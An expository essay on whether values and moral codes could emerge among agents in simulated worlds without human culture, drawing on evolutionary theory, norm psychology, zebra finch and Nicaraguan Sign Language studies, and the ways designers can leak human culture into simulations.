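# Whether values and moral codes can arise in a simulated world without human culture

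## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial agents can spend their whole existence inside a simulated world, a program that tracks where each agent is, what it has eaten and whether it is still alive. Could such agents develop values, shared beliefs and a moral code of their own without any influence from human culture? The question interests people who study the origins of human morality, because they can rerun a simulation with one condition changed, which is impossible with the history of the primates. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Language models pick up human moral talk from the human writing they learn from. A system that learned without human data would lack that source and might have no morality at all. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes testing agents for altruism in such simulations.

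*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated population that makes the question concrete. Its world is a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with land, water and two further resources, energy and biomass. Agents burn energy when they act and need biomass to exist and reproduce. The population can exceed 60,000. Each agent has a small neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, which turns what the agent currently senses into an action. The first agents have random weights. An agent can rest, turn, step forward, eat, attack whatever is in front of it or, once it has gathered enough resources, produce an offspring. The agents never encounter human language, and nobody scores what they do.

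Even so, orderly behaviour appears. On a map with a beach, early agents wandered ashore, got lost and died, and biomass from their bodies built up on land. In one typical run without a compass, the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a comparable run with a compass, agents began at around 150,000 steps to walk inland, eat the remains and return to the water, and the population lasted the full 2 million steps. In other runs, where some agents could see, the sighted agents attacked less often than the blind ones and killed in about three out of four attacks.

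The sighted agents attacked less often, which Bejjani and colleagues took as a hint of specialised predation with better aim. Someone who saw only the number of attacks might instead call these agents peaceable. What would have to be true of a population like this for us to say that it has a morality?

### The terms

A **value** is a state of affairs or way of acting that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an observer recognises it by what the agent will give up for it. If a hungry agent kept leaving food uneaten to stay beside its offspring, that would be some evidence that it valued the offspring's company or safety. Every parent in this world also hands over resources when it reproduces, but this is not evidence of a value, because the program makes the transfer automatically.

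A **norm** is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect others to follow, usually with sanctions behind it. A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for what it did, often at some loss to itself. For example, agents at a crowded shore might leave drinkers alone and attack any agent that strikes one. A regular pattern of behaviour is not enough to make a norm. Agents with a compass formed clumps along the edges of the beach map, but nothing suggests that any of them expected the others to be there or minded when they were not. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* outlines the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that others follow it and expect it of them.

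A **moral code** is a set of norms about how others may be treated, which its holders apply to new cases and keep to even when breaking it would benefit them. The shore agents would begin to fit this definition if they also spared strangers at an inland pool that none of them had seen before, even when they were short of biomass that a kill would have supplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", for codes that a group or individual in fact accepts, from a normative sense, for the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. The question about simulated agents uses the descriptive sense, and whether their code is good is a separate question.

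A definition of morality based on the treatment of others is narrower than human moralities, which also include rules about purity, loyalty and custom. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026) notes that arbitrary conventions often acquire moral force and that the boundaries of the moral remain unresolved. The definition would miss a population whose most solemn rule was about which way to face while eating. However, it captures the one kind of content that every recognised morality shares, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as some concern with avoiding harm to at least some others. Without such a restriction, any rule that a group enforced would count as moral.

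**Culture** is information that affects behaviour and that individuals learn from one another rather than inherit genetically. A young agent that found the inland biomass by following an older one, and later made the trip alone, would have acquired culture. Cultural transmission is the passing of behaviour or belief from one individual to another by observation, imitation or teaching. A **meme** is a unit of culture, such as a habit, phrase or belief, that spreads by being copied. In this population, it might be a habit of turning west on reaching dry ground, which neighbours pick up from each other. Culture is cumulative when it improves or grows over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone.

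These cultural examples are all imaginary because the population of Bejjani and colleagues, as built, cannot have culture, no matter how long it runs. Its agents have no memory and learn nothing during their lives, so parents pass the trip inland to their children only through the weights. Evolution without rewards does not impose that limit by itself. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) evolved agents that adapt within a lifetime. These agents change their behaviour with the density of resources and the presence of others, though this is still some way short of learning from others.

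A **sealed world** is a simulated world whose agents receive no human text, demonstrations or feedback, either directly or through earlier training. The grid world is sealed. A world of language-model agents is not, even if its landscape is bare, because their decisions come from a model trained on human text. A sealed world excludes human culture but is still designed by humans. People decided that the grid world's agents could attack, that they could not speak, and that a killer could eat what its victim was carrying.

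### How the agents come to act as they do

Most work on artificial agents uses **reinforcement learning**, which is learning by trial and error to obtain more reward. At each step the agent senses its situation, acts and receives a number, the reward. A learning procedure then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. Later rewards count too, though usually less than immediate ones. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the procedure is designed to increase the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

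The **reward function** is the rule that scores an agent's experience, and training adjusts the agent to increase that score. It is part of the training set-up and is distinct from the agent's values, since what the trained agent pursues can differ from anything its designer had in mind. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) gives a small example. Ten agents trained together in a large virtual room for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Their reward combined curiosity, measured by how badly each agent's own model of the world predicted what came next, with a metabolic cost. Neither part explicitly involved other agents, yet the trained agents grouped together far more than untrained agents moving at random. Perhaps they had come to prefer company, or perhaps they stayed close because a moving neighbour is hard to predict and so a good source of curiosity reward.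 Measuring the distance between agents cannot show which explanation is correct.

**Evolutionary search** changes a population over generations by repeatedly making varied copies and letting some leave more copies than others. Engineers often rank the candidates with a score they have written, but Bejjani and colleagues did not. When an agent reproduces, the program copies its weights and adds a little random noise to each, and networks that are better at finding food and water leave more descendants. Their model takes the usual mathematical description of a game with many players, removes the reward function and adds a record of who is alive and who their parents are. In John's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026), the study's leader, Aaron Walsman, explains that mutation is the only way an agent changes. Agents that run out of water lose health and die, so even without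 a reward function, selection favours whatever keeps them supplied, much as a reward for drinking would.

A **social dilemma** is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The rules of the grid world can create one. An agent must eat biomass before it can reproduce, so the agent that eats fastest can breed soonest. But new energy grows on uneaten biomass, so if every agent eats that fast, less energy grows for all of them. The simplest model of such a conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player whose choices label the rows.

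| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The exact numbers do not matter so long as their order stays the same. Meeting the same partner repeatedly can make cooperation the better choice, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. To do so, the player must keep some record of what the partner did, which an agent without memory cannot do.

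### Four claims of rising strength

"These agents have a morality" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next. Four claims cover most of the range:

1. **Unwritten preferences.** The agents have preferences that nobody wrote down.
2. **Regard for others.** They give weight to other agents' welfare.
3. **Shared rules.** They share rules and enforce them.
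4. **A reasoned code.** They hold a code that they can extend to new cases and give reasons for.

The order has precedents in the study of animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), distinguished moral sentiments, social pressure and reasoned judgement, and argued that other primates have the sentiments, aspects of the social pressure and only a little of the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* uses a similar order, from psychological altruism through normative guidance to autonomous moral reflection. Researchers are unlikely to agree soon on what counts as morality. Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, describes some who find it in several species, some who find only its building blocks, and some who find nothing remotely like it. Separating the four claims lets observers agree about what a population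 does even if they disagree about whether to call it morality.

The trips inland come close to a preference that nobody programmed, since no line of the program makes an agent walk up the beach and back. But the designers did write in the need for biomass and water, and a network that maps present sensation straight to the next step may produce something closer to a reflex than a preference. The case for a preference would be stronger if agents gave up something to get what they pursued, and kept pursuing it by new routes when the old one was blocked.

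Helpful behaviour is too weak a test of regard for others, because many animals help others to their own detriment without being motivated by concern for them. Biologists and philosophers therefore distinguish biological altruism, which is defined by an act's effects, from psychological altruism, which is defined by its motives. Pigliucci (2007), in *Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality*, recounts an experiment that offers better evidence of motive. Some rhesus monkeys stopped pulling a chain that delivered their food once they realised that it also gave another monkey an electric shock. They gave up something they needed, as the definition of a value requires, but it is less certain what they valued. Pigliucci sees true sympathy, but a monkey might also go hungry to spare itself an upsetting sight, and de Waal lists this kind of personal distress as a separate building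 block.

Shared rules do not require regard for others, since wholly selfish agents could keep a rule out of fear of sanctions. The four claims therefore get stronger without each including the one before. Whether rules need language is less obvious. If a norm had to be stored in the mind as a sentence of a language like English, infants, animals and the grid-world agents could have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes two alternatives. Colombo has proposed that reinforcement-learning systems represent norms implicitly, in stored maps of what different environments reward. Westra and Andrews suggest that some norms may not be represented in any individual mind, but emerge from recurrent patterns of interaction. On either view, a population without language could have norms, and an observer would look for them in who punishes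 whom, and for what.

A reasoned code requires more than the definition of a moral code does. Its holders must be able to give reasons, so they would need their own means of communication. They would also need to treat some rules as more than local habit. The psychologist Elliot Turiel stressed that people judge some acts wrong only because a convention or an authority forbids them, and others wrong regardless, on grounds of harm, rights or justice. An agent that merely obeyed whatever its neighbours enforced would have no use for this distinction. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard sets a stricter condition, holding that morality depends on a capacity for normative self-government that only human beings have. Pigliucci objects that human self-consciousness may largely rationalise decisions the brain has already made. If he is right, many people, as well as the agents, would fail a test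 that required reasons to guide conduct.

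## What evolution and cultural transmission each contribute to morality

People get their morality partly from their genes and partly from one another, and theorists disagree about how much comes from each. The answer affects what a sealed world must contain. If natural selection produced the human conscience, the world needs a population that can evolve under the right pressures, probably for a long time. If people mostly learn to be moral from other people, the world needs agents that can learn from each other, and it might need much less evolution.

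### Accounts that start from evolution

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came close to the human level. He counted sympathy among these instincts, as well as enjoyment of company. A notebook entry quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project describes animals whose sympathy is so active that an individual forgets itself and defends others even when doing so harms it. Defending others despite such harm is the kind of evidence needed to meet the definition of a value.

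In Darwin's account, memory turns these instincts into a conscience. His example was a swallow that abandons her nestlings because her urge to migrate is briefly stronger than her urge to feed them. When she arrives, the urge to migrate has gone, but she is still attached to her young. If she had a human memory, she would keep picturing the nestlings dying of cold and would feel remorse. Later, the animal learns what its group expects through language and the opinion of its neighbours. Darwin thought that some conscience would form, though it would not always look like human morality. He supposed that people reared like hive-bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers.

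The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces how human instincts came to differ from those of other apes. *Questioning origins* groups him with theorists who think morality evolved to enable cooperation among creatures that depend heavily on one another. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he begins with early humans who could no longer feed themselves alone and had to forage with a partner. A hunter who took all the meat would struggle to find a partner next time, so selection favoured individuals who treated partners as equals and resented being cheated. The resulting obligations held only between partners. Much later, populations grew and split into competing groups, and people had to cooperate with group members they hardly knew. Shared customs then showed who belonged, and people came to feel that the group's rules bound everyone, including themselves.

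In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) tested the effect of competition between groups by having people play a public goods game, in which each player can contribute money to a common pot or keep it and still take a share of the pot. When groups competed, players cooperated more within their own group and total output rose. They also felt more anger and guilt when someone broke the cooperative norm. But the players already had adult emotions and a culture, so the experiment is evidence that competition amplifies moral emotions, but doesn't show whether it could create them.

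Someone who followed Darwin and Tomasello would therefore build a world in which the young die without care, so that agents attached to their offspring leave more descendants. Agents would have to work together to get some of the food, could recognise bad partners and refuse to work with them, and would live in competing groups. They would also need to remember what they had done. The grid world of Bejjani and colleagues has hardly any of these features, and its agents have no memory.

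### Accounts that start from culture

In 1976 and 1978 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published papers arguing that selection on both culture and genes had shaped human behaviour. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* recounts that they wanted the simplest possible mathematical models of how the two interact. The resulting theory, gene-culture coevolution, starts from the fact that habits learned from others change which genes spread. Suppose a group has picked up a rule that nobody eats before the hunters return, and members who break it lose food or partners. Genes that make children quick to notice such rules and willing to follow them then spread, although no gene specifies this particular rule. Joseph Henrich and other researchers call this inherited readiness to learn and follow norms "norm psychology".

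*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* describes models that include this readiness in the quantity each agent tries to maximise. A simple version is U = m + ws, where m is the material payoff, s is the satisfaction of complying with the norm, and w is the weight the agent gives that satisfaction. Suppose that stealing a fruit brings 5 units of food and leaving it brings a satisfaction of 3. An agent with w = 1 steals the fruit because 5 is more than 3, while an agent with w = 2 leaves it because 2 × 3 is more than 5. If angry neighbours make thieves lose 6 units on average, the agents with the larger weight eat better and leave more offspring, so w rises over the generations. These agents would also leave the fruit when nobody was watching, which is the part of the definition of a moral code that fear of punishment cannot explain.

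The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich sketched what the inherited machinery might look like. In their model, one component detects signs that a norm exists and works out what it requires. The other stores the rule and produces the motivation to follow it and to punish people who break it. People learn the content of their norms from others but inherit both components.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes that last step. She proposes that people learn from others how to think about norms as well as which norms to follow. She compares this to reading and writing, which are important in many societies but too recent for genetic evolution to have produced a mechanism dedicated to them. She suggests that explicit thought about rules is a "cognitive gadget", her term for a mental skill that children assemble through social interaction.

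Heyes divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary, which means saying what people ought to do. On her account, compliance begins as ordinary reinforcement learning. A Victorian child who earned smiles by standing up when an adult entered would repeat the action until it felt good in itself. Early enforcement may be simpler still. People and many other animals like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant, and an animal in an unpleasant state is more likely to be aggressive, so a child could protest at an odd action without any idea of a rule. In one well-known type of experiment, three-year-olds object when a puppet handles a toy differently from an adult they have just watched. Researchers often read this as an early grasp of norms, but Heyes thinks simpler processes could produce it. Commentary, by contrast, takes language and concepts such as "forbidden",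 which children build up over years of talking with others.

Her case rests partly on evidence that norm learning has no dedicated mechanisms. When people learn which of two options a group prefers, they use the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms as when they learn which of two boxes gives more points. When children aged 4 to 13 are told that a group commonly listens to one kind of music, they disapprove of a member who listens to another kind, as if whatever is common were also right. *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, a commentary on her article, adds that rodents avoid actions that harm other rodents, so some of the ingredients are much older than human culture. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that there is a gadget at all. In his view, people may think about norms much as they think about anything else. Heyes discusses this view in *Rethinking Norm Psychology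 in Good Company* and allows that he may be right.

If Heyes is right, agents in a sealed world that learn from reward and dislike the unfamiliar could begin to comply with norms and enforce them without millennia of selection for norms. But she also thinks humans inherit a starter kit of better general learning and memory, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards. A smile, for example, can teach a child to stand up only because the child already likes being smiled at. None of these traits is specific to norms, but an artificial agent starts without them.

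### A generation without a culture

The theories differ most clearly on whether healthy children who somehow survived with no adults to learn from would have moral norms. Nobody could ethically test this. None of the theorists framed their account as a prediction about such a group, so the last column below is an inference from what they do say.

| Account | What a simulated world would have to supply | What the first generation would probably have |
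|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Social instincts, memory and a capable intellect | A conscience, which group opinion would later shape |
| Tomasello | Food that takes partners to get, choice of partners, rival groups | Fair dealing between partners, then shared customs |
| Gene-culture coevolution | Long evolution in groups whose members learn rules from each other | A readiness to follow norms, but none to follow at first |
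| Heyes | General learners who care about social reward, then generations of culture | Habits of compliance and enforcement, without the idea of a rule |

The two accounts also differ on how quickly norms would appear. If the inherited machinery exists, it could start working as soon as a few habits became common, and the children might have norms before they grew old. On Heyes's view, the children might soon enforce habits on one another, but explicit rules would appear only after cultural selection had rebuilt the gadget, which could take many generations. Darwin argued over an older version of this question with Alexander Bain and with John Stuart Mill, who held that each person acquires the moral feelings. *Darwin against Utilitarians* (2009) quotes the footnote in which Darwin replied that, given evolution, it was "at least extremely improbable" that each individual acquires a moral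 sense during a lifetime. Heyes is closer to Mill, though she thinks culture builds the capacity over many lifetimes.

### Finches that started again without a song

The nearest experiment used zebra finches, whose young males learn to sing by imitating adult males. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), Fehér, Wang and colleagues studied 17 males that had no adult song to imitate. These isolates grew up with their mothers until day 29 after hatching, then lived alone until at least day 120. They sang poorly compared with 52 normally raised males. Some of their notes were noisy and very long, some syllables stuttered, and the rhythm was irregular.

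The team then housed 13 other young males, one at a time, with an isolate as their only tutor. The pupils copied nearly all of their tutor's syllables and invented no new ones. They reproduced syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds accurately but shortened the longer ones. One pupil, for example, cut a 367-millisecond syllable to 243 milliseconds. When a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils used it less than the tutor did. Some of these pupils later became tutors, and the team continued the lineages for up to five generations.

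Song moved back towards the normal, or wild-type, form over three to four generations. On a combined score for fine acoustic structure, isolates averaged 1.3 and wild-type birds −0.4. The first pupils averaged 0.3, and the eight birds of later generations averaged 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from wild type. Rhythm also moved towards the wild-type average of −2 but remained well short of it, averaging 4.1 for isolates, 2.2 for first pupils and 1.4 for later generations. Song in a small colony founded with one isolate male and three females also moved towards wild type, but the team could judge this only qualitatively because they had just one colony.

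A short equation, slightly simplified from theirs, explains why the songs moved in one direction:

P(n+1) = G + cP(n) + E

Here P(n) is a feature of the tutor's song, c is the share of it that carries over to the pupil, and G and E are what the pupil's genes and surroundings contribute independently of the tutor. If c were 1 and copying errors were random, songs would drift without limit. If c is below 1, the founder's influence shrinks with every generation, and the song settles around (G + E)/(1 − c), which does not depend on the founder's song. Fehér and colleagues estimated c at 0.86. The same arithmetic would apply to a rule of conduct that agents copied with a consistent bias. After enough generations, the rule would reflect the learners and their world, regardless of who started it.

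So a culture can rebuild itself quickly without a model to copy. But the song returned because evolution had already fitted these birds' brains to learn zebra finch song. The isolates had also spent their first month with their mothers, so their isolation was not complete. In her dissertation, *Evolution of song culture in the zebra finch*, Feher (2009) claimed the first laboratory demonstration of cumulative culture in nonhuman animals. That is fair in that no isolate could produce the final song alone, but the lineages were recovering something the species already had, and nobody saw them go beyond it.

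Inherited biases don't restore everything, however. In the zoo population of regent honeyeaters, an endangered Australian songbird, only two males, both of wild origin, still sang the typical song of the Blue Mountains. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes how keepers had to teach it to the rest. No young bird learned it in the first year, but by the end of the project 32 males, 42% of the total, were singing it. Inherited dispositions may restore the general form of a culture, while its local traditions, once lost, have to be taught. If morality works similarly, a population starting afresh might arrive at some rule about sharing food but not at any particular group's rule.

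### A language that children made

Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another before the 1970s and no common sign language. Many had worked out "home signs", gestures for their own families, which differed greatly from person to person. In 1977 an expanded school for special education opened in Managua, and a vocational school followed in 1981. By then more than 200 deaf pupils attended. Their teachers used Spanish, with little success, but the children began signing to each other in and out of class. New pupils learned the signs from older ones, and Nicaraguan Sign Language developed as a result.

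Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, compared 30 signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language, ten from each of three cohorts that had joined the signing community at different times. All had begun to sign by the age of six. Each signer watched an animated cartoon and retold it to a peer. The researchers looked at how the signers described events such as rolling down a hill, which has a manner (rolling) and a path (down). A single gesture can show both at once, as they happen in the event, but languages usually express them separately and in sequence. Ten hearing Spanish speakers did the same task, and the researchers analysed their gestures but not their speech.

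| Group | Share of expressions with manner and path in one movement | Share with manner and path in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 1.00 | 0 |
| First cohort (before 1984) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Second cohort (1984–1993) | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 0.38 | 0.73 |

A single expression can do both, so a row may add up to more than 1. The hearing speakers never separated the two elements. The first cohort of children sometimes did, and the next cohort usually did. The first cohort, who were teenagers by then, never fully adopted the change, which suggests that children drive this kind of restructuring. Some signers in every cohort also used sequences such as "roll descend roll", which nest one sign inside another to show that two things happen together.

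Senghas and colleagues interpret the numbers as showing that children have learning abilities that can give a language its basic structure when nobody around them models it. They add that the findings conflict with any theory in which that structure spreads only through culture and leaves no trace in how people learn. This perhaps counts somewhat against Heyes. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, which reviews her work alongside Boyd's, she sees a strong case against an innate module for language, so she would presumably credit the signers' achievement to more general abilities. The cartoon experiment cannot show whether the abilities involved are general or specialised.

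The Nicaraguan signers are also a less clean test of how culture begins than the finches. They took much of their raw material from hearing people's gestures, and some had home signs before they met. More importantly for morality, the children already lived in a society, even though they lacked a shared language. Hearing adults fed them, sent them to school and very likely scolded them, so there is no reason to think that the children's norms were as new as their language.

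### Whether infants prefer helpers

If people inherit moral dispositions, some might appear before a child has had much time to learn. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported a possible example. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a character try to climb a hill while a "helper" assisted it or a "hinderer" stopped it. When offered the helper and the hinderer, most infants chose the helper. They also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. The experimenters concluded that the ability to evaluate others by their behavior is innate.

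The critics argued that infants might simply like whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing when it reached the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded with new experiments that set the bouncing against social cues, and argued that what mattered was whether the climber looked towards its goal. By then, other laboratories were struggling to reproduce the basic effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a related study in which 75% of nine-month-olds had picked a puppet that helped to open a box, and the later literature counts both attempts as failures. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure and found that half the infants,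 16 of 32, reached for the helper.

ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, conducted a much larger test. Lucca et al. (2024) tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and could include 567 of them in the analysis. In the hill scene, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison scene, where the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

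The team concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later or does not exist. In 2026, however, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported the effect in a different scene, with a ball, by measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for, which may be more sensitive. Even a solid effect would not show that the preference is innate, because infants have been fed and comforted for months before they are tested. Heyes cites computer models in which simple associative learning can produce a preference for helpers. Such a preference is also not yet a norm, since an infant can prefer a helper without expecting anyone else to help.

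The finches and the signers are therefore the better guide to how a culture begins, and they show that it can start without a teacher. But in every known case, the learners had inherited dispositions shaped by their ancestors' social life. The finches descended from many generations of birds that learned songs from each other, and the signing children from many generations of people who relied on communication. Even Heyes, who gives genes a small role, thinks babies are born with an interest in faces and a liking for approval. Agents with random initial weights inherit no such dispositions, so these have to evolve inside the simulation or come from its designer.

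## Keeping human culture out of the simulation

Even if agents start with random weights, their designer has to supply much else, and any of it may bring human culture into the simulation. Leaving out human text is therefore not enough. Anyone who wants to build a world sealed off from human culture, or to check a claim that one exists, should inspect at least seven channels through which that culture could enter.

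### Seven channels

1. **Pretrained weights.** A network that has already learned from human material keeps what it learned, so an agent that runs on a language model has absorbed human opinions about theft before it meets its first neighbour.

2. **Human language.** Words carry distinctions. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* suggests that the simplest useful test world could be a text game in which agents type commands and a language model replies. Even an agent with random weights would have to learn there that English separates "take" from "steal", and to use the two words correctly it would have to work out who owns what. A language that the agents invented themselves would not raise this problem.

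3. **Demonstrations and human players.** Agents can pick up human conduct without any words. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), agents built by the AI company DeepMind learned to follow an expert through an obstacle course. Scripted programs played the expert during training, and people took over only in tests. If people had played the expert from the start, their habits, such as waiting for a slow follower, could have ended up in the agents' weights.

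4. **The reward function.** A designer who rewards agents for sharing has in effect told them to share. Other rewards transmit less. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, rewarded agents for punishing whatever their group tended to punish and penalised them for punishing anything else. Nobody told the agents what to punish, but the designers did give them a motive to go along with the group.

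5. **The set of possible actions.** A "punish" button presupposes punishment. The agents that Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) can fire a "punishing beam", which costs the user 20 points and the target 35. Animals have no such action. They bite, and whether a bite is a punishment depends on what provoked it. The grid world of Bejjani and colleagues is closer to nature in this respect, because its single attack kills whatever stands in the nine squares ahead, for any reason or none. Shared norms may not need the button at all. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents settle on common norms without sanctions, though their designers built in a procedure for inferring rules from what others do.

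6. **The choice of runs.** Researchers decide which simulations to continue and which to publish. Suppose that agents happen to share food in 5 runs out of 100, and the researchers publish one of the five. Readers will see a generous population. Repeated choices can do more. If researchers keep the half of their worlds that they prefer, copy those and choose again, each round can pass on up to one bit of information about their preferences. Twenty rounds could then single out one rule from about a million. Dog breeders have put human preferences into animals in much the same way. Bejjani and colleagues limit this influence by running nearly every experiment for 2 million steps or until the population dies out, whether or not anything interesting happens.

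7. **The words observers use.** Here culture enters the description and leaves the agents untouched. Vinitsky and colleagues count an "approval event" whenever an agent could zap a neighbour and does not. An agent that is busy eating therefore "approves" of everyone in range, and one that zaps a rival to get at a berry "disapproves" of it. The definition works well enough in the mathematics, but a reader could easily take it as evidence of moral attitudes. Observers can reduce the risk by first recording who did what to whom and adding the moral vocabulary only if further tests support it.

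### Content and conditions

People design even a sealed world, so it is useful to distinguish content from conditions. Content includes instructions about how agents should treat one another and direct rewards for treating one another that way. A condition only determines what happens when agents act. Telling agents that theft is wrong is content, because it transmits a moral view. Making food scarce, as a drought would, is a condition, and the agents may respond by sharing, hoarding, fighting or moving away.

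The experiment of Köster and colleagues contains an example of a condition and an example of content. One type of berry is poisonous. The poison has no effect for 100 steps, and after that every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. This is a condition, because a natural environment could contain the same poison. The program also changes the colour of any agent that eats a forbidden berry, and an agent that hits the offender with the beam earns 35 points, or 15 after the 20 points deducted for firing. The colour change and the reward are content, because they make the berry taboo whether or not it does any harm. In one version of the experiment, the program forbids a harmless berry as well.

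Penalties are easy to misclassify, because the same loss can come from the program or from other agents. Suppose there are two worlds in which an agent that takes food from another's store loses 6 units on average. In one, the program subtracts the 6 units automatically. In the other, owners sometimes stay near their stores and fight, and thieves get hurt. The agents may learn to leave stores alone in both worlds, and an observer who watched only the thieves might see no difference. But the designer of the first world has written a law against theft, whereas any protection of property in the second comes from what the agents do.

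### AlphaZero

The best-known case of learning without human examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. Strong chess programs of the time, such as Stockfish, judged positions by features that human experts had designed, and typically opened their games from a prepared book of moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned without such features or an opening book, by starting with a network of random weights and playing against itself.

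For each position, the network produces a set of move probabilities, p, and an estimate, v, of how the game will end. A search then looks ahead 800 times from that position and arrives at better probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. When the game is over, the rules give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

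(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better. The second shrinks as the network's first guesses at a move get closer to what the search found, which gives the next search a better starting point. The third keeps the weights from growing too large, and the constant c sets its strength.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. Nobody had shown it the 12 openings that people play most often, but it discovered all of them and played each one frequently at some point in its training. Agents in a sealed world might likewise arrive at a rule against stealing because it solves a problem that humans also faced. An investigator who suspects a leak therefore has to check the channels through which human culture could have entered, because a resemblance to human morality is not evidence of one.

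Silver and colleagues list what people supplied. The network's inputs and outputs had the shape of the board. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to look ahead, recognise the end of a game and score it. The designers also adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and ended very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

The scoring is the most important item on the list for a study of values. If someone reversed the sign of z, the same procedure would train a program to get itself checkmated. AlphaZero learned how to win on its own, but people chose winning as its goal. Agents trained the same way could learn their skills without a human teacher and still have a goal that came from people.

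### Is a designed world always a cultural product?

The rules of chess are themselves part of human culture, and a critic could extend the point to every simulation. People choose the terrain, the food and the actions, and their ideas shape those choices. A designer who has read Tomasello might include prey that takes two agents to catch, then report that the agents have learned to share. On this view, whatever arises in the simulation is human culture, passed on indirectly through the designer's choices.

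Taken strictly, the objection that people designed the world rules out too much. Zebra finches rebuilt their song over several generations in cages that people had made, with tutors that people had chosen, yet nobody concludes that the song came from the researchers, because nothing in the cages or the schedule contained it. The natural reply is therefore that a designed world is a problem only if someone could work out the agents' moral code from its design.

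The taboos in Köster and colleagues' simulation fail by that standard, because the program lists the forbidden berries. Köster and colleagues state that they did not model how the rules emerge. The result for Vinitsky and colleagues' simulation is mixed. Half of the agents earned double reward from red berries and half from green, and all did better if the group planted a single colour. The colour they settled on and enforced varied from run to run, and in some runs it was blue, which none of them preferred. The rule "plant blue" was not in the program, but "punish what your group punishes" was, because the designers wrote it into the reward.

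To "read off" a rule from the design here means to find the rule itself, or a reward for following it, already in the program. It isn't enough that the design determined the outcome, because everything in a simulation follows from its program and its random numbers. It also isn't enough that a clever person could have predicted the outcome. Many people would have guessed that the grid world's agents would evolve their trips inland, but only by thinking about what would help an agent survive.

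This reply only partly answers the objection. A designer could try different sets of conditions until the agents began to share. No single condition would contain a rule about sharing, but the designer's morality would still have entered through the choice of which worlds to keep. This is the same problem as choosing which runs to keep, on a larger scale, and similar precautions apply. Researchers can fix the conditions in advance, publish the worlds in which nothing moral happened, and let people with different moral views design some of the worlds. The designer's preferences would explain little of the sharing if it appeared in most of a wide range of worlds, but might explain most of it if it appeared in only one finely adjusted world.

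### A channel left open on purpose

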